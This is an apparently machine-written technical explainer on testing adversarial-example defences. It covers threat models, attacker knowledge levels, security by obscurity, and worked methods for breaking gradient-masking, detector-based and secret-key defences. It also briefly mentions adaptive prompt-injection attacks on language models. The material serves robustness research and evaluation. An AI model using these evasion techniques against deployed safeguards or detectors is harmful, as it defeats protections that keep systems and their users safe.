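# What to tell an adaptive attacker when testing the robustness of a machine-learning defence

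## Defences, attackers and levels of knowledge

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err. The standard case is a photograph whose pixel values have been changed by amounts that a person would hardly notice. In an example from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a network correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels the altered version "bus". Spam filters, malware detectors and filters for indecent images all face people who gain from such errors.

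A defence is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make adversarial inputs fail. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), most defences for image classifiers work in one of three ways: developers train the model on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly, add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or clean each input before it reaches the model.

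People test a defence by attacking it, and the result depends on what they are told beforehand. They might learn how the defence works, how the developers trained the model, or the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). Or they might only be able to send inputs and read the answers. It therefore helps to be exact about what the test measures and what an attacker can know.

### Two measures of robustness

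For an original input $x$ with correct label $y$, the model outputs $f(x)$. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong and its distance from the original, $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$, is at most a small budget $\epsilon$. Distance is a substitute for how similar the two inputs look to a person, which nobody has a good formula for. Common choices are the Euclidean distance and the largest change to any single pixel value.

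Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give two usual measures. One is the worst-case loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. For each input, take the alteration within the budget that does the most damage, then average over inputs. The other measure is the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, where a perturbation is simply the change made to the input:

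$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\,f(x')\neq y} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\right]$$

A robust model has a low value on the first measure and a high value on the second.

A toy classifier illustrates both. It takes two numbers, $(a, b)$, computes the score $3a + 4b - 10$, and outputs "positive" when the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The input $(2, 2)$ scores $6 + 8 - 10 = 4$, so the output is "positive", which we suppose is correct. The score falls fastest in the direction $(-3, -4)$, by $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ for each unit of Euclidean distance. Within a budget of 0.5, the lowest score an attacker can reach is $4 - 2.5 = 1.5$. The loss rises as the score falls, so this is the worst case, and the output is still correct. The smallest successful perturbation has length $4/5 = 0.8$. It ends at $(1.52, 1.36)$, where the score is exactly zero and the output flips. If distance instead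 means the largest change to either number, the score can fall by 7 per unit and the smallest successful perturbation is $4/7$, about 0.57, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its distance measure.

Attack algorithms divide along the same line, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Projected gradient descent moves the input in small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and brings it back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The attacks of Carlini and Wagner instead balance loss against distance to look for the smallest change that succeeds. In both cases the attacker chooses the function to optimise, called the attack loss. This may or may not be the same function as the training loss, which the defender minimised when training the model.

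Published evaluations mostly report simpler figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Attack success rate is the share of attempted targets on which the attack succeeds. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) count as targets only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. So if a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 45 of those, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%.

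These figures are all averages, and some inputs can be much more vulnerable than the average. Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of a model's training images, choosing images close to the border between two classes, and then trained the model with a standard defence. When the model had learned the wrong label for an image, an attack changed its prediction back to the original label 91.1% of the time. Attacks with the same budget succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images.

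### Why a test has to look for the best attack

Each formula contains an optimum over every permitted alteration. Evaluators usually cannot compute this optimum exactly for a large network, so they use the best attack they have found instead. A poor attack makes a defence look more robust than it is, because it underestimates the worst-case loss and overestimates the smallest perturbation and the robust accuracy.

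Suppose attackers of the toy classifier have a Euclidean budget of 1. An attacker who only thinks of changing $a$ can get from $(2, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$, where the score is 1, and will report that the classifier held. An attacker who changes both coordinates can reach $(1.4, 1.2)$, where the score is $-1$, and will report that the same classifier failed. The first attacker would estimate the smallest successful perturbation as $4/3$, but it is 0.8.

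Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, the signal that tells an attacker which way the loss rises, which stops standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Using attacks built for the purpose, they fully circumvented six of the seven and partly circumvented the other. By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench*.

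A defence should be tested against an adaptive attacker, one who designs the attack around that particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Surviving such an attacker is a bare minimum and does not indicate whether the defence will withstand later attacks. MagNet, for example, is a defence that combines detectors with a cleaning step. Its developers tested it only against adversarial examples made without knowledge of it, as Ge, Chau and colleagues (2018) recount in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*. Other researchers then broke it by adding a term to the attack loss for evading the detectors.

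More recent figures show how large the difference can be. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP, a model that links images to text, and tests it on ImageNet photographs. Robust accuracy was 39.6% when the attack ignored the defence's detector and 27.2% when the attack also tried to suppress it. When the attack put too much weight on the detector, robust accuracy rose to 34.7% because the attack became worse at causing misclassifications. The figure to quote is the lowest, 27.2%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a model will read, to divert it from the user's task. For one model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over the defences tested, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8%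 with adaptive attacks that had access only to outcomes, not parameters.

Full knowledge of a defence does not guarantee a good test of it. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their inventors. The inventors knew their own defences fully, but their attacks did not fit them, often because they had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Even with full disclosure, an attack can be weak because of haste, bad settings or a wish for the defence to survive.

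Certified defences are a partial exception because they come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the model's answer on a given input, and this proof holds whatever the attacker knows. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems. Most claims of robustness therefore still rest on the failure of attempted attacks.

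### The threat model

A threat model states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker a defender claims to resist. Carlini and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A malware writer wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless and has no use for the opposite error. The attacker's capabilities cover the size and kind of change allowed and the number of queries. An attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the stated limits. If the developers claim robustness up to a Euclidean distance of 1.5, a successful attack at distance 3 may be useful, but it doesn't refute that claim.

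Disclosure changes the attacker's knowledge, which has several parts. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) lists four: the training data, the model's features, the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the learned parameters. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know, sorts this knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training and the defence. Under either list, a defender can disclose one item and withhold another, for example by revealing the training loss but not the parameters.

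Assumptions about what an attacker knows of how the defence works usually start from Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should stay safe even if everything about it is public except a small, replaceable secret.

### Levels of access

Four levels cover most evaluations. The target model, in what follows, is the exact trained model under attack, including its parameters.

| Level | What the attacker has | In the case of the toy classifier |
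|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target model, its parameters and the defence | The formula $3a + 4b - 10$ |
| Translucent-box | The defence, architecture, training procedure and data distribution, but not the parameters | The knowledge that the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, and how the developer fitted the three numbers |
| Black-box with scores | Answers to queries, with numerical scores | Sends $(2, 2)$, receives 4 |
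| Black-box with decisions only | Answers to queries, with the final decision and nothing else | Sends $(2, 2)$, receives "positive" |

Three of these can be ranked, because anyone who holds the parameters can compute the scores, and anyone who sees the scores can read off the decision. Fenaux and Kerschbaum order them this way. Translucent-box access falls outside this ranking because it lets an attacker train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, but includes no answers from the target itself. An attacker may have both translucent-box knowledge and permission to send queries, and an evaluation that grants both should record both.

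The names are not standard, which makes results hard to compare. "Translucent-box" comes from Ge and colleagues, who note that other researchers call the same thing "black-box". *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a "non-interactive black-box" attacker who knows the architecture and the training procedure, which is close to translucent-box access. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for everything between the extremes, including an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data. That attacker would have white-box access under the definitions in the table, provided they also knew the defence. A reader who sees "robust to black-box attacks" should check what the attackers had access to.

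A decision-based attack is a black-box attack that uses only the final decision, such as a label or "blocked", and no scores. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or a working copy of it, from its answers to queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed that this was possible against commercial services. Keeping the parameters secret may therefore not stop an attacker who can only query the model, since the attacker may not need them or may be able to recover them.

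### Telling evaluators and telling the public

Deciding what to tell the people who test a defence is separate from deciding what to tell everyone else, including real attackers. People often confuse the two decisions.

Evaluators are told how a defence works so that they can find the best attack. NIST gives the same reason for white-box testing, which makes very strong assumptions but shows how a system fares against the worst-case attacker. Withholding details from evaluators also slows them down. When Athalye and colleagues studied the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as they did evaluating their security.

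Telling the public about a defence serves a different purpose from telling a test attacker, and carries different risks. Publishing research code and trained models lets outsiders catch mistakes, and the 2019 guidance strongly recommends releasing both. For a company with a product in use, the same release may help an attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports tests of nine transfer attacks across 181 image models. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model and then uses it on the target. On average, the attacks did more damage when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, so merely announcing that a model has a defence can sometimes help an attacker.

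That finding supports telling evaluators more as much as it supports telling the public less. Fenaux and colleagues found that using only undefended surrogates, as earlier benchmarks had, can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Testers who didn't know that the target had a defence could easily make the same choice, and their report would then overstate the target's robustness.

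"Real attackers won't know this" is a poor reason to keep something from a test team. The test would then measure the defence and the secret together, and the result would no longer hold once the secret got out. Giving a test team the parameters doesn't require publishing them. A company can give a contracted team the complete model under a confidentiality agreement and tell its customers only that the test took place.

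## Deciding which details may stay secret

In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if the enemy captures it. An army can change a key overnight, but it needs longer to replace every device and manual its soldiers carry, and the enemy will eventually get hold of one. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the point as "the enemy knows the system" (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*).

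Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. But they let a defender keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if the defender can justify doing so. That information can then stay hidden even from evaluators who otherwise have white-box access.

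### Two conditions on a secret

A detail may generally stay secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system must learn nothing about the secret from the answers.

Carlini and colleagues give an example of a secret that fails. Suppose a defender adds one fixed random vector to the output of a network with three classes. An attacker sends an image that plainly belongs to the third class, and so expects the output $(0, 0, 1)$. The system returns $(0.3, -0.1, 1.2)$. Subtraction gives the secret:

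$$(0.3, -0.1, 1.2) - (0, 0, 1) = (0.3, -0.1, 0.2)$$

The attacker can now subtract this vector from every later answer. The guess of the output doesn't have to be exact. If the network's real output was $(0.01, 0.01, 0.98)$, the true secret is $(0.29, -0.11, 0.22)$ and the attacker's estimate is off by at most 0.02. The defender can replace the vector very easily, but each replacement stays secret for only one query.

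Now suppose the defender draws a new vector for every query from a distribution that the attacker knows. Subtraction still reveals the vector, but the defender will not use that vector again. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret because only the particular draw is hidden.

An acceptable secret may still give little protection. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and then adds a random border. In its developers' own tests, the strongest attack had left the network 32.8% accurate on images it originally classified correctly. They had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. At each step, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings and changed the image in the direction that worked best on average. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they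 counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Against another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, averaging over ten random choices per step was enough. Test attackers therefore need to know the distribution of the random choices, but they can usually succeed without knowing which ones the defence will make.

### Applying the conditions item by item

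Athalye and colleagues list what a defender might reveal or hide: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness used at test time, and whether the attacker can send queries and what kind of output they return. They think any compelling threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. They also object to limiting the attacker's computing power artificially, for instance by allowing fewer than several thousand attack steps.

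The table applies the two conditions and this minimum to the details a defender is most likely to want to hide. Some of the verdicts are less clear-cut than others.

| Detail | Easy to replace? | Can an attacker learn it? | Withhold it from test attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | No, a new one means a new model | Often, since many developers start from published designs | No |
| Defence algorithm | No, a leak means devising another defence | Assume so | No |
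| Training loss | Only by retraining | Assume so | No |
| Training data | No | In part, since models can leak their data | For privacy or legal reasons only |
| Weights | Only by retraining | Possibly, through queries | Only if the threat model says so |
| Key | Depends on whether a new key requires retraining | Needs testing | Only if it meets both conditions |
| Detection threshold | Yes, within a narrow range | Usually, in a few queries | No |
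| Random seed | Yes, if the defender draws a new one for each query | Not usefully, if it is new each time | Yes if new each time; otherwise treat it as a key |

The training loss is part of the training algorithm, so the minimum already covers it. Hall and colleagues raise one argument for hiding it, which is that people tend to game a metric once they know a system optimises it. They also warn that an analysis with the metrics blacked out is likely to be significantly incomplete. The second point seems much stronger for a robustness test, because the test attacker's job is to game the system.

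Training data is the least replaceable item in the table. If a hospital's patient scans leak, the hospital can't readily replace them. Developers still often have good reasons to withhold data. Hall and colleagues note that disclosing private training data may create serious legal and ethical risks for developers, and that even black-box access to a model can reveal some of it. A defender can keep the data private for those reasons without counting its secrecy as part of the defence, and can give test attackers similar data.

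Weights are a harder case because replacing them may not undo a leak. The defender can retrain from a new random start, which takes a full training run. But Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, recall an early finding that the same small perturbations can fool different models trained on similar data. Unlike a replaced cipher key, which is worthless, the old weights still give an attacker a very good surrogate for the new ones. A defender who relies on hiding the weights also has to test whether queries can reveal them.

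A detection threshold is a weak secret. The defender can change it quickly, but not by much, because a low threshold rejects honest users and a high one lets attacks through. It is also easy to find. Suppose a detector gives every image a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and rejects anything above 0.62. An attacker who knows how the detector works can compute scores and choose which images to submit. If an image scoring 0.5 passes and images scoring 0.75 and 0.625 fail, the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 0.625. Each further query halves the range, which is about 0.001 wide after ten queries in total. Hiding which component blocked a request would make this search harder.

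Whether a random seed acts as a key depends on how often the defender draws one. Drawing a new seed for each query only provides fresh randomness, but if the defender chooses a seed once, trains the model with it and then reuses it for every input, that seed acts as a key.

### Defences that depend on a secret key

Some researchers have built defences around the exception for keys. An early one is the detector in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018). It relies on the attacker not knowing a key or the parameters of one layer, but assumes that the attacker knows the network's structure and all its other parameters.

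*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) invokes the exception and cites both conditions. In the simplest version, the defender cuts each image into small blocks and rearranges the values in every block in the same order, both in training and in use. The key determines that order. A block of 4 by 4 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 48 values, which gives about $10^{61}$ possible orders, too many for an attacker to try them all. Another version encrypts some of the values instead. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the encrypted version classified 92.30% of unaltered images correctly, and 91.48% under projected gradient descent with a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel value. A model with adversarial training classified 46.44% correctly under the same attack.

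It is doubtful whether the key meets either condition. To replace it, the defender has to retrain the model, which is much slower than changing a password. AprilPyone and Kiya state that an attacker can't extract the key from the training data or the model, but they also assume that the attacker never sees an output produced with the correct key. Their black-box attackers query the model using keys of their own. Yet in one of the two deployments they propose, the provider stores the key and applies it to incoming images, so an ordinary query would return an output produced with the correct key. Their attacker has the weights, which Athalye and colleagues don't require, but lacks the normal query access that they do require.

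Two years later Rusu and colleagues broke the pixel-rearranging version without finding the key. Their attack used the weights, the training data and the training loss, all of which the threat model already allowed.

For example, suppose a version of the toy classifier may swap its two input numbers before scoring them, and the developer keeps secret whether it does. The attacker knows the scoring formula, $4 \times \text{first} + 3 \times \text{second} - 10$, and knows that the training data include the input $(0, 3)$ with the label "positive". This input would score $0 + 9 - 10 = -1$ without a swap, which gives the wrong label, and $12 + 0 - 10 = 2$ with one, which gives the right label. The attacker concludes, without sending any queries, that there is a swap.

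For a real image classifier, the attacker can't try every rearrangement and instead trains a substitute for it. Let $f$ be the classifier that expects rearranged images, with its known weights held fixed, and let $h_\psi$ be a new network with adjustable parameters $\psi$ that takes ordinary images. The attacker chooses the parameters that make the pair classify the training data as well as possible:

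$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the original training loss. The attacker can compute gradients through all of $f(h_{\psi^*}(x))$, so projected gradient descent works on it as it would on any undefended model. The attacker then uses the resulting images against the real system.

Robust accuracy fell to 0%, whether the budget limited the largest pixel change or the Euclidean distance. Other attacks valid under the same threat model had left it at 69% for Euclidean distance. The enormous number of possible keys gave no protection because the attacker never needed the right one. A defender who wants to rely on a secret should therefore check whether it meets the two conditions and whether an attacker could succeed without knowing it.

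Rusu and colleagues also built their own key-based defence, LINAC. For each image, the defender fits a tiny network to predict each pixel's colour from its position, then gives the classifier that network's internal values instead of the pixels. A secret 64-bit seed determines the random starting point and the order of the fitting. Guessing the seed did not work. The classifier was over 93% accurate with the correct seed, but averaged about 30% across 100,000 random seeds, with a maximum of 57%.

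Even so, the defence looked weaker as the attacks improved. With the largest pixel change limited to 8/255, robust accuracy was 81.91% against adversarial examples built on an ordinary undefended model. It fell to 37.04% when the attack combined four methods with 23 source models, and to 35.32% under the substitute-network attack. Under the Euclidean budget, robust accuracy against the substitute-network attack was 61.23%. The seed stayed secret throughout, so 81.91% was too high even for an attacker who never learns it. The last figures may also be too high, because under this threat model the attacker can't see the real system's outputs on chosen images either.

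MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), who include both developers of the block-rearranging defence, concede in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* that adaptive attacks can bypass it. Their new version hides more from the attacker, who knows the mechanism, the training data and most of the weights, but not the key or the weights of the first and last layers. This secret is considerably easier to replace than the old one because the defender starts from a public model and retrains only those two layers, in one pass through the training images.

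MaungMaung and colleagues also tested the defence on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. With a single key, accuracy on unaltered images was 71.98%, compared with 80.15% for the undefended model. Robust accuracy was 64.74% when the attacker used the public model as a surrogate, and 70.65% when the attacker also retrained it with a guessed key. The better-informed attacker did worse, so 64.74% is the figure to quote. MaungMaung and colleagues describe a provider who offers the classifier as an online service to possibly hostile users. However, they built all their attacks on the attacker's own copies, so the results don't show what queries to the real service might reveal. They call for further testing against adaptive attacks.

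### The argument over obscurity

These results are part of an older dispute about "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Most security researchers reject it. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) lists norms that apply to all security work, and one is not to rely on secrecy for core parts of a system. Its reasoning is that a scheme that has survived thorough testing is better than a secret one that may be easy to break.

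Hall and colleagues' main objections are that relying on obscurity is risky and can create a false sense of security, and that experience suggests it also weakens systems indirectly. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in 2004, for example, that before researchers routinely published software bugs, companies denied that the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them. In machine learning, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that obscurity is to blame for much of a wasted decade, because ad-hoc defences relied on it, looked effective under weak evaluation, and ultimately failed.

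Schwinn and colleagues also describe a check for this problem. Any classifier should fail if an attacker may change an image without limit, even replacing it with a different one, so a defence that still appears to hold is probably just obstructing the attack. They found in 2025 that this check didn't carry over directly to language models, because even attackers with no limit on their changes needed considerable manual effort to succeed. Evaluators of language models therefore had one less way to notice that a good result depended on obscurity.

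Much of the general case against obscurity rests on experience. Park and Park (2026), who share the majority view, say in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* that the field has lacked theoretical or empirical foundations for it, and they try to supply a theoretical one. In their model, good hackers report the flaws that they find and bad hackers exploit them. Each hacker chooses one system to examine. Open systems cost nothing to examine and closed ones cost something. A hacker's chance of being the first to find a flaw depends on skill:

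$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the hacker's skill, $w$ is a weight that rises with skill, and the sum runs over everyone who examines the same system. Bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to make the effort of examining a closed system. In an invented example, there are 80 good and 20 bad hackers, all equally skilled, and 10 of each choose the closed system. The probability that a bad hacker finds the first flaw there is 10/20, or 50%. The other 70 good and 10 bad hackers choose the open system, where the probability is 10/80, or 12.5%.

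Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, every open system is more likely than any closed one to have its first flaw found by a good hacker, and less likely to have it found by a bad one. The number of hackers need not be very large. If an average of five hackers from a large population examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%.

The model covers only one of the arguments against obscurity, and it fits adversarial examples imperfectly. Park and Park assume that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. They believe that openness is still better in practice when everybody faces a small cost, but their proof doesn't immediately extend to that case. More importantly, an early report from a good hacker helps mainly because the developer can repair the flaw. Software developers can often issue a patch, but a classifier's developers may have no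 reliable fix. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that, for roughly this reason, AI should be compared with biosecurity instead of computer security. An early report would still warn people not to rely on the defence, but that is a smaller benefit.

Obscurity may also be useful as an additional layer. Hall and colleagues concede that if a developer builds in the best available protections and keeps the design private, attackers may well find it harder to break. Pavlovic (2011) goes further in *Gaming security by obscurity*. Modern cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power, but also that if an algorithm for breaking a system exists, the attacker will find it. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer" and points out that real attackers also have limited ability to reason and program. A defender might exploit those limits by making a system hard to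 understand, or by learning about the attackers. Pavlovic presents this as a research direction, and admits that in practice people pursue obscurity with no discernible method.

Results on image classifiers give some support for this. LINAC kept 35% robust accuracy against attackers without the seed, whereas the substitute classifier, through which an attacker can compute gradients, had 0%. Athalye and colleagues reduced one image-cleaning defence to 0% accuracy, but add in a footnote that it may be stronger against an attacker who does not fully know the exact cleaning process.

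Such an advantage may not last. Pavlovic's argument depends on attackers being limited as programmers, and Park and Park note that AI tools have since made finding flaws far more efficient and opened it to many more people. Athalye and colleagues also reject the idea that a slower attack means a more robust model. In their view, two otherwise equal defences are equally robust even if adversarial examples take ten seconds to make for one and one second for the other. For a company trying to deter casual attackers, a secret could still be worthwhile if it adds enough to the time, queries or money an attack takes. The company should support that claim by measuring these with and without the secret.

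## Disclosing the defence mechanism and the training loss

Test attackers should normally have the defence algorithm and the training loss, because neither makes a good secret. A good attacker will usually look for the part of the defence that makes standard attacks fail, and either remove it or replace it with something easier to work with. They then choose an attack loss that rises exactly when an input comes closer to fooling the whole defended system, including any detector.

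In most published tests on image classifiers, the attackers also had the weights. The inventors of these defences had usually run standard attacks with the same weights, so comparing the two results gives a rough idea of how much attackers gain from knowing the mechanism and using that knowledge properly.

### Gradient masking

Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested left attackers without a useful gradient to follow, which researchers call gradient masking.

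Suppose the developer of the toy classifier rounds each input number to the nearest tenth before computing $3a + 4b - 10$. Moving from $(2, 2)$ to $(2.001, 2)$ now leaves the score at 4, and so does any other tiny move. The slope is zero in every direction, so projected gradient descent stays where it started. But $(1.4, 1.2)$, at a distance of 1, still scores $-1$, so the classifier is about as weak as it was before the rounding.

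An attacker using a standard loss function can easily mistake a useless gradient for robustness. Standard attack software follows whatever gradient it gets, and when the gradient is useless, it returns an image that fails to fool the model and gives no error message.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the slope. The score then falls fastest in the direction $(-3, -4)$, as before. The attacker takes a step in that direction, runs the result through the real classifier, including the rounding, and repeats.

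Athalye and colleagues turned this into a general method. Write the defended classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is a cleaning step that changes an image only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The slope of $g$ is then roughly the slope of a step that does nothing, which gives, at the current image $\hat{x}$:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image, then computes the undefended classifier's gradient at the cleaned image. If the hard-to-differentiate step does more than clean the image, the attacker finds or trains a smooth function that approximates it. The attacker uses this approximation only for the gradient and still computes the output with the real step. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation for both, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective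 against another.

They distinguish three causes of this kind of masking, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Example | What an informed attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no slope, or an unstable one | Rounding pixel values | Uses a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | Resizing each image at random | Averages the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long chain of computation, in which slopes shrink to nothing or explode | Cleaning an image by running a network over and over | Searches only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged |

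The developers of all nine defences had claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Each attack stayed within the developers' perturbation limits. Of the seven defences that masked gradients, four fell to 0% accuracy, one to 5% and one to 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy because imperfections in its implementation hindered the theoretically best attack. Its underlying principle gave no protection.

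Disclosing a training loss doesn't break every defence. The other two defences used adversarial training and did not rely on masking. One of them kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its developers' claims. Its published training loss is the worst-case loss within the budget, averaged over the training images. An attacker who reads it learns that the model has already been trained against the attack they were about to try.

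Some developers have masked gradients on purpose. In k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020, each layer of the network passes on only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps and the gradient at a single point doesn't reliably show how the loss changes nearby. The developers reported 13.1% robust accuracy, or 50.0% with adversarial training.

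Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the mechanism that they should find the direction in which the loss rises on average across a small neighbourhood of the image. They estimated this direction at each of 100 steps from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the plain version of the defence and 0.16% for the version with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone does much better than that, so the masking had made the model worse.

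### Matching the attack loss to the defence

An attacker with usable gradients still has to choose which loss to maximise. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a consistent loss, meaning one whose higher values always correspond to stronger attacks. Many of the evaluations they reviewed used a loss without this property. Even a perfect optimiser may maximise such a loss without finding a successful attack.

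For example, suppose the toy classifier, without the rounding, has a detector that rejects any input scoring below $-0.5$, because unperturbed negatives rarely score lower. An attacker with a budget of 1 who pushes the score as low as possible reaches $(1.4, 1.2)$, which scores $-1$ and is rejected. An attacker who knows about the detector aims for a score of $-0.25$ instead, by maximising $-|s + 0.25|$, where $s$ is the score, and reaches $(1.49, 1.32)$, which is 0.85 from the original input. The classifier gets this input wrong and the detector accepts it.

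A real detector from 2019 had a similar weakness. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's class scores shift too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Standard attacks tend to produce images on which the network is abnormally confident, and these are easy to spot. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and looked for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same scores. The classifier misclassified every resulting image, and the detector caught only 17% or 10% of them, depending on the version. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

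Changing the training loss can cause the same mismatch, even without a detector. The usual training loss for a classifier is softmax cross-entropy. Softmax converts the network's class scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy penalises a low probability for the correct class. Many stock attacks maximise this loss, which is a sensible default for a network trained to minimise it.

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied replaces softmax cross-entropy. Each class $i$ has a fixed target point $\mu_i$. The network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and the classifier picks the class whose target is nearest to $g(x)$. The developers originally evaluated the defence with an attack that treated the negative distances as class scores and used softmax cross-entropy as its loss. Accuracy under this attack was 24% on CIFAR-10.

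Tramèr and colleagues looked at the scores and found them very odd. The largest was usually near 0 and the others near $-200$. Softmax turns a gap of 200 into odds of about $10^{87}$ to 1, which a computer will typically round to certainty, so the loss has almost no slope. They first divided all the scores by a constant. This doesn't change any of the classifier's answers and shouldn't help a sound attack, but accuracy fell to 18%. They then dropped softmax cross-entropy and minimised the distance to a wrong target directly, trying each class in turn:

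$$L_i(x') = \lVert g(x') - \mu_i \rVert_2^2$$

Accuracy fell below 0.5%, even though the attack's loss didn't exactly match the classifier's rule. The loss included only one distance, whereas the attacker needs the wrong target to be nearer than the right one.

The ensemble-diversity defence also changes the training loss, but here the knowledge turned out to be useful in a different way. Its developers train several networks together and combine their predictions. They want the networks to differ, so that a small perturbation is less likely to fool them all, and they minimise:

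$$L(x,y) = \sum_{m} L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_m(x), y\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(f(x)\big) - \beta V^2$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy of network $m$. $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the combined prediction, which measures how spread out that prediction is. $V$ is a volume that grows as the networks disagree more about the wrong classes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term. The developers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

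Tramèr and colleagues read this loss and saw nothing in it that should mask gradients, so they expected a standard attack to work. They suspected that the developers had stopped their attack too early, since it used only ten steps. They kept the same attack loss and improved the search.

| Change, added to those above it | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Developers' own attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
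| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original | 5% |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0% |

Testers who hadn't seen the training loss could have spent a long time designing a new attack loss for this defence, even though they didn't need one.

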